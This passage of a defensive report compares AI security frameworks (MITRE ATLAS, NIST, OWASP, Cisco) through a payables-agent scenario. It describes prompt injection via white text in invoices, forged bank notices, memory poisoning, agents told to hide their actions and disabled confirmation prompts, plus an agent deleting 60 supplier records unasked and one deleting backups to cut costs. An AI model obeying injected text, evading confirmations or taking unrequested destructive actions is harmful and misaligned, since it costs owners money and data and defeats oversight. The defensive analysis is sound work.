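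Among the newer ATLAS entries, numbered T0081 to T0115, 21 techniques and sub-techniques apply only to agents. MITRE rates 13 of them Demonstrated, six Realized and two Feasible. The Realized ones include stealing data through an agent's tools, destroying data through those tools, and launching the attacker's own agent inside the victim's systems.

The labels reflect the evidence for a technique, not how often attackers use it. A technique becomes Realized after one known incident, but one that criminals use every week could remain Demonstrated if victims don't notice or report it. A parent technique can also have a higher label than one of its sub-techniques. Tool poisoning is Realized, for example, although one of its sub-techniques is only Feasible.

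MITRE's labels could easily mislead the manufacturer. The closest match in ATLAS for a forged notice of a supplier's new bank details is probably AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, which includes false information that an agent's tool retrieves. MITRE rates this technique as only Feasible, but criminals have long sent forged notices of this kind to human clerks, and an agent that reads the same mailbox will receive them too. The company should use the labels to order its tests, and keep in mind any fraud it already knows from its trade.

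### Growth since autumn 2025

Version 5.0.0 of ATLAS, released in September 2025, was the first with a substantial set of agent techniques, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. Zenity counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques, adapted from its own matrix of attacks on agents, while MITRE lists 15. The additions include poisoning an agent's memory, changing its configuration, finding out which tools it has, and collecting passwords from documents it can search. MITRE also renamed an older technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, as AI Agent Tool Invocation.

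| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0.0 (September 2025) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| 5.1.0 (November 2025) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| 2026.05 (May 2026) | 16 | about 101 | about 69 | 35 | 57 |

The November figures come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's changelog. The May figures come from CyberDefenders and EC-Council, a training body. EC-Council counts 170 techniques because it includes sub-techniques, while CyberDefenders counts about 101. With sub-techniques included, ATLAS grew by about half in eight months. The June and July releases added at least ten more entries, including the three sub-techniques of tool poisoning.

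Some of this growth comes from ordinary techniques that MITRE copied from ATT&CK, such as extracting stored passwords from an operating system, because the passwords may also open AI services. Other entries cover attackers who use AI themselves. Generate Malicious Commands, for example, cites malware from the hacking group APT28 that used a language model to write its commands. An organisation that wants only attacks on its agents can look for the label "Agentic AI", but it would then miss ordinary break-ins that might give an attacker access to those agents.

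Much of the recent work on ATLAS came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense set up in 2024. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit the project with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. They thank 16 companies, including five banks, Microsoft, Siemens and the hospital operator HCA Healthcare. Most of these companies have their own AI systems to protect, although a few, such as CrowdStrike and Fortinet, sell security products.

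MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. This suits a field where attacks change quickly but creates work for anyone who maintains tests or training based on the catalogue. A company could reasonably check each release for new Realized techniques and do a full review once or twice a year.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human supervision. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes MITRE's analysis of security incidents involving it. The analysts matched the behaviour to ATLAS tactics and techniques, then drew the attack flow, a diagram of how each step led to the next. From this they identified the "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on.

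Defenders can use chokepoints to decide where a safeguard will be most effective. For example, a criminal could attack the payables agent by hiding instructions in an invoice, forging a notice of new bank details, or getting a false entry into the agent's notes. These attacks would all normally end in a payment to an account the company has never paid before, so holding every such payment until the clerk has phoned the supplier would interrupt all three.

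Sundar does not name the chokepoints, but additions to ATLAS shortly before the 9 February announcement suggest what the investigation found. MITRE created entries for several techniques between 28 and 30 January 2026. In one, attackers take over an agent on a victim's computer and use it to control the computer remotely, and they may tell it not to report its actions. In another, they break out of an isolated environment, for instance by switching off the agent's requests for confirmation so that its tools run directly on the host computer.

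A later entry, Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts, mentions OpenClaw Hub, a public collection of add-on tools, as a place where attackers can distribute poisoned ones. MITRE warns that such collections may be largely unregulated. All of this suggests that owners of similar agents should vet each add-on before installing it and keep the settings that require confirmation where the agent cannot change them.

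The investigation was faster than is usual for a reference document. Cunningham and Dotter report that Secure AI helped produce a first "Rapid Response Report", probably this one, as a model for analysing major incidents soon after they happen. The drawback of working this quickly is that early incident reports are often incomplete. A chokepoint in one agent's incidents may also not matter for an agent with different tools, so the manufacturer would have to draw its own attack flow.

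### Lateral movement and groups of agents

According to a note from March 2026, ATLAS lacks lateral movement (spreading from one compromised system to others), command and control (communicating with compromised systems to direct them), and several techniques for multi-agent systems.

The note was wrong about the first two when it appeared, because MITRE had already added Command and Control as a tactic in April 2024 and Lateral Movement in October 2025. Under Lateral Movement, MITRE singles out agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts. Command and Control includes a Realized technique in which attackers hide their messages in an AI service's normal traffic. MITRE cites SesameOp, a backdoor that Microsoft reported in November 2025 and that used an OpenAI service this way.

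The claim about multiple agents is better supported. None of the techniques numbered since September 2025 specifically covers hijacking an agent that assigns work to others, forging messages between agents, or misusing authority as it passes from one agent to the next. OWASP has a separate entry for insecure communication between agents.

ATLAS partly covers attacks on groups of agents. According to MITRE, changing a configuration file can affect every agent that shares it, and a single malicious message in a shared chat channel can influence how an agent later treats other participants. One mitigation in ATLAS is to give a tool shared by several agents the permissions and restrictions of whichever agent is using it. An analyst can therefore describe many attacks on groups of agents by combining entries. But a team that works through the catalogue entry by entry, without first mapping how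 its agents are connected, could overlook the handovers between them.

### NIST's taxonomy

NIST's reference covers adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against them. The current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of the next edition under the same title and a new number, SP 2400-102 E2026. The draft is by Maia Hamin and four co-authors, all of whom worked on the 2025 edition, and is open for comments until 18 December.

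The draft arranges attacks by type of machine learning, lifecycle stage, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to the OECD's summary, the 2025 edition defines goals by the property an attacker wants to violate: availability, integrity or privacy. The table applies the classification to an invoice with hidden instructions.

| Question | Possible answers | The invoice |
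|---|---|---|
| What type of system is it? | Predictive or generative AI | Generative |
| When does the attack happen? | For example during training, or once the system is in use | In use |
| What does the attacker want to violate? | Availability, integrity or privacy | Integrity, if the agent pays the wrong account; privacy, if it reveals bank details |
| What can the attacker reach or change? | Anything from a public input to the training data | Emails that the agent reads |
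| What does the attacker know about the model? | Anything from nothing to every detail | Little or nothing |

The last two answers are useful to a defender. Keeping the model's details secret would hardly protect the manufacturer, since this attacker doesn't need them. Limiting what the agent may do after reading an email would help, because email is the only thing the attacker controls. For an attacker who poisons training data, the answers would be different, and the model's developer would have to do most of the defensive work.

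The 2025 edition of the taxonomy already included the security of agents under generative AI, along with supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, and misuse. For each category of attack, it gave mitigations and assessed their limits. The draft differs mainly in emphasis. It focuses on attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations, and has an index of these attacks separate from the general one (NIST, 2026).

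In a presentation on the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, which introduced the first index, Vassilev said the index would allow precise references to individual attacks and mitigations and support compliance-checking products and university courses. "We tested for prompt injection" doesn't specify which attacks were tested. A purchase contract can refer to a particular indexed attack so both parties know what the vendor has to test. Index references would also make the security test report that NIST's framework calls for under Measure 2.7 more precise. Until the final version of the current draft appears, contracts should cite the 2025 edition, because comments may change the draft's categories or numbering.

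### Analysts, testers and everyone else

ATLAS is mainly for people who study attackers or imitate them. CyberDefenders wrote its guide for analysts who monitor networks, engineers who write detection rules, and investigators who respond to incidents. The guide recommends going through each tactic for every AI system and asking what an attacker could do with the access the system exposes. Red teams can use the techniques to plan a test and report its results. Defenders can compare the techniques with their logs to find attacks that the logs would miss. CyberDefenders finds that most teams have such gaps around the model itself, for example because nobody audits an agent's prompts and tool calls.

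MITRE is also turning some of the catalogue into tests teams can run. Secure AI wrote scripts that reproduce prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and let the tester choose the model. MITRE plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, its software for simulating attacks. Teams could then repeat a test after each model update. But the first scenarios involve chatbots, so someone testing the payables agent would have to add its payment and record-editing tools.

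NIST names a much broader audience for its taxonomy: everyone responsible for designing, developing, deploying, evaluating or governing AI systems. It will probably be most useful to people who write documents such as test specifications, standards and contracts. NIST wants the taxonomy to inform other standards and future practice guides. The finance director governs an AI system and so belongs to the stated audience, but would use the detailed classification for little more than looking up terms in a vendor's test report.

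After a suspicious payment, an investigator would use ATLAS to work out what the attacker probably did before and after the step that left evidence. When the vendor plans a new version of the agent, NIST's categories help its designers check which kinds of attacker they have left out. Neither reference helps much if the agent misread a correct invoice, because both classify attacks.

The manufacturer has no threat analysts or red team, and reading through 170 techniques would be a poor use of the clerk's time. The manufacturer can ask the software vendor which ATLAS techniques it has tested against this agent, which release of the catalogue it used, and what happened in each test. Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093) should be on the vendor's list, because MITRE's examples of how malicious instructions can arrive include emails and invoices.

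## Where do the frameworks overlap, and what does each miss?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), its generative AI profile, OWASP's agentic Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS all contain advice for a company whose agent has just made an expensive mistake. Two such mistakes by the accounts-payable agent, one caused by an attacker deceiving it and one with no attacker involved, show how much that advice overlaps.

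### A forged invoice

A criminal emails the manufacturer an invoice that looks like one from a regular supplier. It contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, for AI systems to pay a different account. The agent follows the instruction and sends $38,000 to the criminal. The clerk sees the payment on the weekly list but has no reason to question the account number. The manufacturer learns of the loss three weeks later, when the real supplier asks to be paid.

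| Document | Closest name for the event | Relevant advice | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | No name for the attack; the agent is not "secure and resilient" | Make people responsible for the risk (Govern 2); test security (Measure 2.7); be ready to switch the agent off (Manage 2.4) | Which attacks to test for and how to block them |
| Generative AI profile | Indirect prompt injection, part of the Information Security risk | Have a red team try prompt injection; set criteria for deactivation | Limits on tools; approval before payments |
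| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | Agent goal hijack (ASI01), which leads to tool misuse (ASI02) | Filter incoming text; sign the agent's goal; limit tools; approve individual actions | Who is responsible for the risk; how much loss is acceptable |
| ATLAS | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application (AML.T0093), then AI Agent Tool Invocation | Have a person approve actions with serious consequences | Who is responsible for the risk; where to set the threshold for approval |

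The profile, OWASP's list and ATLAS all describe prompt injection, but their uses overlap much less. An investigator could use ATLAS to reconstruct the attack from the invoice's arrival to the payment. The vendor could use OWASP's list to redesign the agent so that text in an invoice can't replace its goal. Someone could use the profile to plan a test of the repaired agent. The manufacturer needs all of this work, but it also needs a person to make sure it happens.

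The AI RMF does not mention prompt injection, but Govern 2 calls for accountability structures so that the right people are empowered, responsible and trained to manage AI risks. The profile shares this requirement because it adapts the framework, but it adds no actions on executives' responsibility. If the finance director chose documents by searching for "prompt injection", the search would miss the AI RMF, and the company might have three descriptions of the attack without having put anyone in charge of preventing it.

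*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the same division of labour for red teams, calling NIST the "operating model" and OWASP the "field manual". It recommends turning each OWASP entry into a set of tests with starting prompts, ways to vary them (paraphrase, translation or disguise), a rule for what counts as a failure, and a link to the fix. For goal hijack, the vendor could start with the white-text invoice, translate the instruction into German, reword it as a payment reminder, and count any change of account as a failure. NIST's framework would add a reason to repeat the tests, a person responsible for them and a record of the results.

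### Deleted supplier records

Some suppliers appear twice in the manufacturer's database, so the agent can't match their invoices. It deletes 60 records that look like duplicates and then pays the invoices on time. Eleven of those records were for separate branches with their own bank accounts. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything or noticed that its editing tool allowed it to.

| Document | Closest name for the event | Relevant advice | What it leaves out |
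|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | No name for the action; the agent is not "valid and reliable" | Define human oversight (Map 3.5); monitor the agent in use (Measure 2.4); be ready to switch it off (Manage 2.4) | Which permissions to remove |
| Generative AI profile | None of the twelve risks fits well | Set criteria for deactivation; repair what went wrong; test fallback arrangements | Limits on tools; ways of reversing a completed action |
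| OWASP's agentic Top 10 | Tool misuse (ASI02) or rogue agent (ASI10) | Narrow the limits on each tool; monitor for unusual behaviour | Who is responsible for the risk; how much loss is acceptable |
| ATLAS | None without an attacker | None for accidents, though approval before an action would also help here | Accidents |

ATLAS is the least useful here because it catalogues attackers' methods. It does include a technique for destroying data through an agent's tools, and the damage in the supplier database would look much like the result of such an attack. An investigator who started from that entry could lose days looking for an intruder.

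Two OWASP entries could apply, tool misuse and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate tool misuse with Amazon Q, a coding assistant. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it ran destructive commands because a malicious extension had switched on automatic approval for all its tools. Sotiropoulos and colleagues' example of a rogue agent, one that deletes backups to reduce costs, is closer to the manufacturer's case. The advice on tool misuse would lead the vendor to remove the delete function, while the advice on rogue agents would lead it to monitor for unusual deletions. Monitoring reveals the problem only after some records have gone, so the manufacturer should ask for the function's removal whichever code it records.

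The AI RMF applies equally well to the deletion and the forged invoice, because human oversight, monitoring and a working off switch are useful with or without an attacker. But the framework is so general that a manager could work through all 72 subcategories without finding out that the editing tool can delete records.

Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, distinguish safety (unintended failures) from security (deliberate attacks) and argue that the two require different methods of assessment. A company that collects only security documents will be better prepared for the forged invoice than for the deletion. By contrast, the guidance on control incidents that three US agencies issued in October would probably apply more to the deletion than to the invoice.

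### How much of the threat list do the documents cover?

Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure coverage more broadly, for systems of several cooperating agents. They wrote a technical description of such systems in 86 chapters, then prompted a generative AI model to look for threats to each component and connection, and to explain why each threat differed from those that a single AI system faces. The model produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed them, and the researchers revised or removed those that were redundant, wrongly described or out of scope. They organised the threats into 193 main items in nine categories.

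Next, the researchers scored 16 frameworks on every item. A score of 1 means minimal guidance, 2 means moderate or indirect coverage, and 3 means direct and specific mitigation. A framework's coverage is the share of items on which it scored at least 2. The researchers report no measure of agreement between scorers in their account of the method.

OWASP's agentic guidance had the highest coverage, at 65.3%, followed by ATLAS at 52.8% and NIST's AI RMF at 48.7%. The generative AI profile was in the lowest group, which the researchers attribute to its narrow scope. The weakest category was non-determinism, meaning that an agent can respond differently to the same input, with an average of 1.231 across the 16 frameworks. This matters for testing because an agent that handles an invoice correctly in one run may handle the same invoice wrongly in the next. Data leakage averaged 1.340, and trust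 exploitation, which includes attacks that make one agent believe another too readily, averaged 1.369.

The study's abstract wrongly states that no framework covers a majority of any category. One framework covers 65.3% of the whole list, which is impossible without covering more than half of at least one category. The results support the weaker claim that no category reached an average score of 1.6 across the 16 frameworks.

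### What the percentages leave out

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as coverage. OWASP scored 3 on 14.5% of the threats, and ATLAS on 9.8%. Most of their coverage is therefore moderate, and moderate coverage can be very general. The US Government Accountability Office published an accountability framework for federal agencies' AI in 2021, before companies used agents of this kind. The framework has no specific technical controls and never scored 3, yet it covers 40.9% of the threats to multi-agent systems. One reason is that Nguyen and colleagues count a general duty to supervise AI as moderate coverage of much narrower problems, such as employees who approve requests without reading them.

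Every threat also has the same weight. Injection, the attack in the forged invoice, accounts for seven of the 193 items, while non-determinism and data leakage account for 34 each. A framework with no coverage of injection would gain less than four percentage points by covering it fully. That improvement would matter far more to the manufacturer than the small gain suggests, because anyone can email its agent.

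Some low scores result more from the list of threats than from gaps in the frameworks. Five items scored 1 in all 16 frameworks. Three of these concern two specialised planning methods, and a fourth is a catch-all item, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", which a framework is unlikely to address by name.

The names in the ranking can also mislead readers about what was scored. The OWASP entry combines five documents, so someone who reads only the Top 10 gets less than the score suggests. The AI RMF entry includes NIST's separate taxonomy of attacks, which supplies most of the entry's specific security advice. Nguyen and colleagues describe the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, which came several months before MITRE added its first substantial set of techniques for agents. The current release would probably score higher.

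The scores also don't measure whether a company that follows the guidance suffers less harm. The researchers compared documents rather than working systems, and they present their threats as plausible, not as confirmed weaknesses in particular products. A coverage score combines different functions. A framework can earn a 2 either for requiring a company to appoint a responsible person or for including a partial technical defence, but the company can't substitute one for the other.

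### Comparisons by authors with their own frameworks

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* includes Cisco's own framework in its comparison, whereas Nguyen and colleagues did not include one of their own. It rates Cisco's framework, ATLAS, NIST's attack taxonomy, OWASP's lists and industry guidelines "yes", "partial" or "no" on seven dimensions. Cisco's framework gets "yes" on all seven. ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists get one "yes" each, and the industry guidelines get none. This result was predictable because the dimensions largely match the principles on which Cisco designed its framework.

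Cisco gave its own framework a "yes" for multi-agent systems and tools before adding a dedicated agentic taxonomy, which it planned to do after the report's publication. Its complaint that OWASP's lists are hard to turn into controls partly applies to its own first release, which didn't fully match its categories with controls. Cisco's taxonomy is still much more detailed than a top-ten list, with 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques for attacks, and 25 categories of harmful content.

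Huang and colleagues ask whether two assessors with the same evidence would reach the same result. They rate the AI RMF as highly dependent on the assessor and ATLAS as moderately so. They also give ATLAS a "yes" for treating attacks individually but a "no" for tying its assessments to evidence. Their own framework again gets the best ratings.

| Comparison | Question | NIST | OWASP | ATLAS | Authors' own framework |
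|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | What share of 193 multi-agent threats does it cover at least moderately? | 48.7% (AI RMF with attack taxonomy) | 65.3% | 52.8% | None |
| Cisco | Does it cover multi-agent systems and tools? | Partial (attack taxonomy) | Partial | No | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Does it treat attacks individually? | No (AI RMF) | Not included | Yes | Yes |

The comparisons disagree most clearly about ATLAS. Cisco gives it a "no" for multi-agent systems and tools, while Nguyen and colleagues rank it first of 16 frameworks on trust exploitation. They differ partly because an analyst has to combine several ATLAS entries to describe a forged message between agents, and whether that counts as coverage is a matter of judgement. But the "no" for tools was already too harsh in December 2025, because by then ATLAS had entries for stealing data through an agent's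 tools and for finding out which tools the agent has.

The framework by Huang and colleagues builds on ATLAS. Assessors score a system's controls from 0 to 3 using evidence such as configuration files and scan reports. Software then uses ATLAS's links between techniques and mitigations to calculate how feasible each attack remains. In a test on five open-source projects, the researchers recalculated the results as if certain controls were at full strength. One project's overall index fell from 324 to 266, but its worst-case risk did not change because controls against some techniques were still missing. The payables agent could likewise improve on most measures while an attacker could still get from the mailbox to the bank.

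### Who makes the crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the items of one framework with those of another. It can save an organisation from doing the same work twice. For example, if the manufacturer's vendor has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it might use a crosswalk to check how much of the AI RMF it has already covered.

NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* web page lists such tables for the AI RMF. NIST made some of them, but many come from other organisations. Microsoft provided the crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001. INCITS, a US committee for information technology standards, provided the crosswalks to ISO's guidance on AI risk management and on impact assessment. Others come from public bodies or standards organisations in Singapore, Japan and South Korea.

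NIST staff review each submitted crosswalk before listing it. The other framework must be free to use, and the crosswalk must not advertise a product and must reflect the contents of the AI RMF accurately. NIST does not set the same accuracy requirement for the other framework's contents. It also warns that a listing is not an endorsement and does not mean that either document fully covers the other.

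In June 2026, the list had no crosswalk to OWASP's lists or to ATLAS. OWASP has since published its own, the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists with controls in 25 frameworks, including NIST's, ATLAS and the EU AI Act. It is open source, so users can correct a bad match without waiting for the next edition. OWASP will need that help to keep up with 25 frameworks, since ATLAS alone now changes every month.

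### Why a match is not compliance

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* optimistically describes an early crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other. That aim is reasonable, but a match in a crosswalk shows only that somebody considered two items related, not that the same evidence would satisfy both.

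The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping* describes a mapping error that the company, which sells crosswalks, found in its own data. C5, a German cloud security standard, has a criterion titled "Access to cloud customer data", which had been matched with rules that restrict access in eight other frameworks. The criterion requires a provider to notify customers within 72 hours when someone accesses their data, so a provider could meet either requirement without meeting the other.

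Published crosswalks to the AI RMF match provisions that differ in less obvious ways. In one hosted by NIST, INCITS matches Govern 2, on accountability, with two clauses of a draft of ISO/IEC 42005, one on allocating responsibilities and the other on an approval process. The ISO document concerns impact assessments, which examine how an AI system might affect people. The manufacturer could make someone responsible for writing such an assessment and still have nobody trained to stop the payables agent.

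Microsoft's crosswalk, also hosted by NIST, matches Govern 1.3 with clauses on assessing and treating AI risk in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. Govern 1.3 covers how an organisation uses its risk tolerance to decide how much risk management a system needs. A completed risk assessment for the payables agent would not show how the manufacturer decided that the agent needed more scrutiny than a spam filter.

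Matches can also be very uneven in size. In the crosswalk to AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, NIST (2023) matched Govern 1 with 17 items under nine headings, from transparency to fairness. A company that has completed one of the 17 has a match but may have done very little of what Govern 1 requires. Singapore later matched AI Verify with the generative AI profile, in a crosswalk that NIST (2025) hosts. The profile suggests management actions, while AI Verify centres on standardised tests, and a system could pass or fail a test on a given day whether or not the company has a policy.

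Even identical terms can have different meanings in different frameworks. Chhabra and colleagues use "prompt injection" for some events without an attacker, such as a badly worded request that accidentally overrides earlier instructions, while ATLAS uses it only for attacks. A crosswalk that matched the terms by name would therefore group accidents with attacks.

An organisation can check a match between two frameworks by asking whether the evidence it collected for one would satisfy an auditor of the other. A crosswalk might sensibly link OWASP's goal hijack with Measure 2.7, since both concern security. But OWASP's remedies include a filter on incoming text, while Measure 2.7 calls for a documented evaluation. A vendor that installed the filter without testing it would not satisfy Measure 2.7, and it would still need the filter to stop forged invoices even if it had a test report. The link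 is still useful as a prompt to test the filter and file the result.

The gaps between two frameworks can be more informative than the overlaps. OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026) checks the agentic Top 10 and AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, against each other. It identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or stronger requirements, particularly on agents' identities, containing agents while they run and checking components from suppliers. A buyer whose vendor complies with AIUC-1 could ask the vendor about each of these areas.

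Some crosswalks match threats with the controls that address them. MITRE's SAFE-AI report, for instance, matches ATLAS threats with controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, so a threat without a control shows up as an empty row. Nguyen and colleagues found such gaps in a US Department of Defense guide that matches AI threats with military security controls. The guide had no applicable control for prompt injection through web content, which an agent that reads the web will encounter.

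### One taxonomy or several?

Cisco argues that organisations now face a fragmented set of documents, each with a partial solution, and that one taxonomy should cover attacks, harmful content and the supply chain. An attacker may use the same prompt injection to get past a content filter and to steal data, even if different documents cover the two. A shared vocabulary would also help companies exchange information. Cisco proposes extending STIX, a standard machine-readable language for describing cyber threats, so that security tools could recognise AI attacks as well.

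The manufacturer's forged invoice shows why this would be useful. The vendor might file the event as ASI01, an outside investigator might file it as AML.T0093, and the company might enter it in its risk register as an Information Security risk. Someone who later searched all three sets of records for similar attacks under one of these labels could miss the other two entries. A wider taxonomy would also cover events that existing lists exclude. Kumar and colleagues marked 36 of the 487 events in their registry as outside the scope of OWASP's agentic list, mostly failures of perception and planning in systems that don't use generative AI.

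But even with a single taxonomy, some events would need several codes. Using OWASP's list alone, Kumar and colleagues assigned an average of more than two codes per event. Cisco lists detection evasion under supply chain compromise, but notes that the technique serves nearly every other aim an attacker might have. Chhabra and colleagues don't try to make their categories mutually exclusive, because real attacks combine several patterns.

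A large taxonomy is also hard to keep consistent. In one passage of Cisco's report, the code OB-002 stands for data theft, but in the full list it stands for jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules). AITech-1.3 is "Multi-Agent Prompt Injection" in the same passage and "Goal Manipulation" in the list. Such errors are easy to correct in a single report but would be harder to correct after thousands of companies had copied the codes into contracts and incident records.

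Separate documents can change at different speeds. MITRE can add an attack to ATLAS within weeks, while a company would not want its rules on responsibility to change every month. Separate documents can also use different standards of evidence. ATLAS relies on documented attacks, which lets a security team with little time start with those that criminals have used. Cisco criticises it for relying on these instead of anticipating new ones, but other documents can warn about new attacks.

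Cisco and Huang and colleagues at Southampton also disagree about whether to combine safety and security. Cisco treats them as two parts of one risk framework, while Huang and colleagues keep them apart. The payables cases partly support both approaches. A company would investigate the forged invoice by looking for its sender, and the deletion by examining the agent's reasoning and permissions. But requiring approval before consequential actions could stop both the payment and the deletion. The company could therefore keep one list of safeguards and two procedures for investigation.

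Unifying the frameworks' names makes more sense than merging the documents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe OWASP's agentic list as part of a "shared language" that connects to OWASP's other lists and severity scores, which is a modest version of this idea. ATLAS, OWASP and NIST could keep their own documents but publish matched identifiers with release numbers. Investigators could then search across all three, and each publisher could still revise its text.

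The manufacturer can do this itself in a few lines. Its record of the forged invoice could start with a plain sentence about what happened, followed by OWASP's codes, the ATLAS technique with its release number, and the AI RMF subcategory that the company neglected. The deletion would get a similar entry, with the ATLAS line left blank. The plain sentences matter most because they will still be clear after the codes change.

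## How does a governance requirement become a technical control?

After losing $38,000 to the forged invoice, the manufacturer's finance director decides that the payables agent may not pay out more than $10,000 without a person's approval. This governance measure doesn't affect the software until other people act on it. The table shows the steps from the decision to a test.

| Step | Who does it | Result | Documents that help |
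|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Finance director | A limit of $10,000 | AI RMF (Map 1.5, risk tolerance) |
| Written policy | Financial controller, who runs the accounts department | A page that defines what counts towards the limit | AI RMF (Map 3.5, human oversight) |
| Named owner | Finance director | The controller's name, with the power to change the limit | AI RMF (Govern 2, accountability) |
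| Permission limit | The bank, on the controller's instructions | A login for the agent that cannot release larger payments | SP 800-53; OWASP's agentic Top 10 (ASI02 and ASI03) |
| Approval step | The vendor builds it; the clerk uses it | A screen that shows the invoice and the account on file | OWASP's agentic Top 10; ATLAS |
| Log entry | The vendor and the bank | A record of each payment, approval and refusal | SP 800-53 |
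| Test | An outside tester | A dated report | AI RMF (Measure 2.7, security testing) |

### Writing the rule down

No framework supplies the $10,000 limit, so the director has to set it by weighing possible losses against the clerk's time. Suppose 24 of the agent's 400 weekly payments exceed $10,000. At five a day, the clerk can check all of them properly, with a phone call about any new account. A limit of $1,000 might produce 150 requests a week, and the clerk would soon approve them without looking.

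The director's rule also has a loophole. A criminal could send four forged invoices for $9,500 each and collect the same $38,000. The written policy therefore has to count payments to the same account together. If *x* is the new payment and *S* is what the agent has paid to that account without approval in the past seven days, the clerk must approve the payment whenever

*x* + *S* > $10,000.

The first $9,500 still goes out, but the second payment would bring the total to $19,000, so it waits for the clerk.

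A criminal with several bank accounts could get around this rule too. The policy therefore needs a cap on the total the agent can pay without approval, say $40,000 a day. Over five working days, the agent could pay at most $200,000 this way before the clerk's weekly review. If the company can't afford to lose that much, the director should lower the cap or have the clerk review payments daily.

The controller owns the limit and may lower it immediately, for instance when payments look wrong, but needs the director's signature to raise it. The clerk and the vendor may not change it.

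### Setting and testing the limit

The limit can go in the agent's instructions, in the scaffolding or at the bank. A sentence in the instructions is the weakest choice, because hidden text in an invoice may override it. Code in the scaffolding checks payments against the limit regardless of what the model has read, but the vendor could change that code in an update without the manufacturer noticing. Neither the agent nor the vendor can change a limit that the bank applies to the agent's login. Some banks can enforce a maximum per payment and per day but not a seven-day total for each account. The scaffolding then has to keep the running total, with the bank's simpler limits as a backup.

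The clerk's approval should cover one invoice, one amount and one account. The agent can edit supplier records, so it could otherwise get a payment approved and then change where the money goes. Any such change has to cancel the approval. If the clerk doesn't answer, the system holds the payment until the clerk approves it.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) outlines a suitable log entry. The entry records who started the run, the agent, the action, the decision under the rules, the approval and the preceding step. It also includes a hash of the result, a short code that no longer matches if someone alters the result later. The manufacturer would add the amount, the account number and the limit in force that day. It should log refusals too, because a series of refused payments just over $10,000 may be the first sign of an attack.

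The tester should bypass the model and send payment requests directly to a test copy of the bank connection. Otherwise the model might decline to make a suspicious payment, and the tester would not learn whether the limit works.

| Request | Result if the limit holds |
|---|---|
| One payment of $10,000 | Paid |
| One payment of $10,000.01 | Held for approval |
| Two payments of $6,000 to the same account in one week | Second payment held |
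| One payment in euros worth $10,400 | Held |
| An approved payment of $15,000 whose account number then changes | Held again |
| A payment of $15,000 that nobody approves for three days | Still held |
| An attempt to raise the limit using the agent's login | Refused |

Any other result is a failure. The tester should also remove the limit from the test copy and run everything again, because a test that still passes would not detect a missing limit. Tripathi and colleagues outline similar tests for other rules. In one, an agent that is only allowed to search tries to delete a record, and the test passes only if the system refuses and logs the refusal. The manufacturer should repeat its tests whenever the agent, its tools or the bank connection changes.

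### Agents that borrow an employee's login

These precautions fail if the agent uses the finance director's bank login, because it could then both request and approve a $38,000 payment. The log would attribute the approval to the director, so accountability fails along with access control. Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, meaning that a person who did something cannot credibly deny it later.

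NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, calls lending credentials to agents a common pattern and warns that it creates particular problems for financial transactions. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. The bank could then record that the payables agent requested a payment and the clerk approved it.

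A separate login is still risky if it relies on a permanent key. Anyone who copies the key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST recommends short-lived, narrowly limited access tokens instead, and points to OAuth 2.0, an existing standard for delegating access. A server that the manufacturer trusts would issue the agent a token for one task. The token would specify which service the agent may use and what it may do there, and would expire within minutes. The bank would check the token before acting.

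Extensions to OAuth can tighten these controls further. Rich Authorization Requests can narrow a token from "make payments" to, say, one payment of $4,200 to one account. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key that the agent holds, which makes a stolen token much less useful. Another specification, Transaction Tokens, is meant to ensure that authority shrinks as one agent delegates work to another.

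NIST also warns of approval fatigue, and that an agent that can ask its user for information can also ask for a password and then impersonate that user. As one remedy, NIST mentions an approved "flight plan" for the agent's actions. The clerk could approve Monday's larger payments as a list of invoices, amounts and accounts, and the agent would then ask only about departures from the list.

### NIST's identity project

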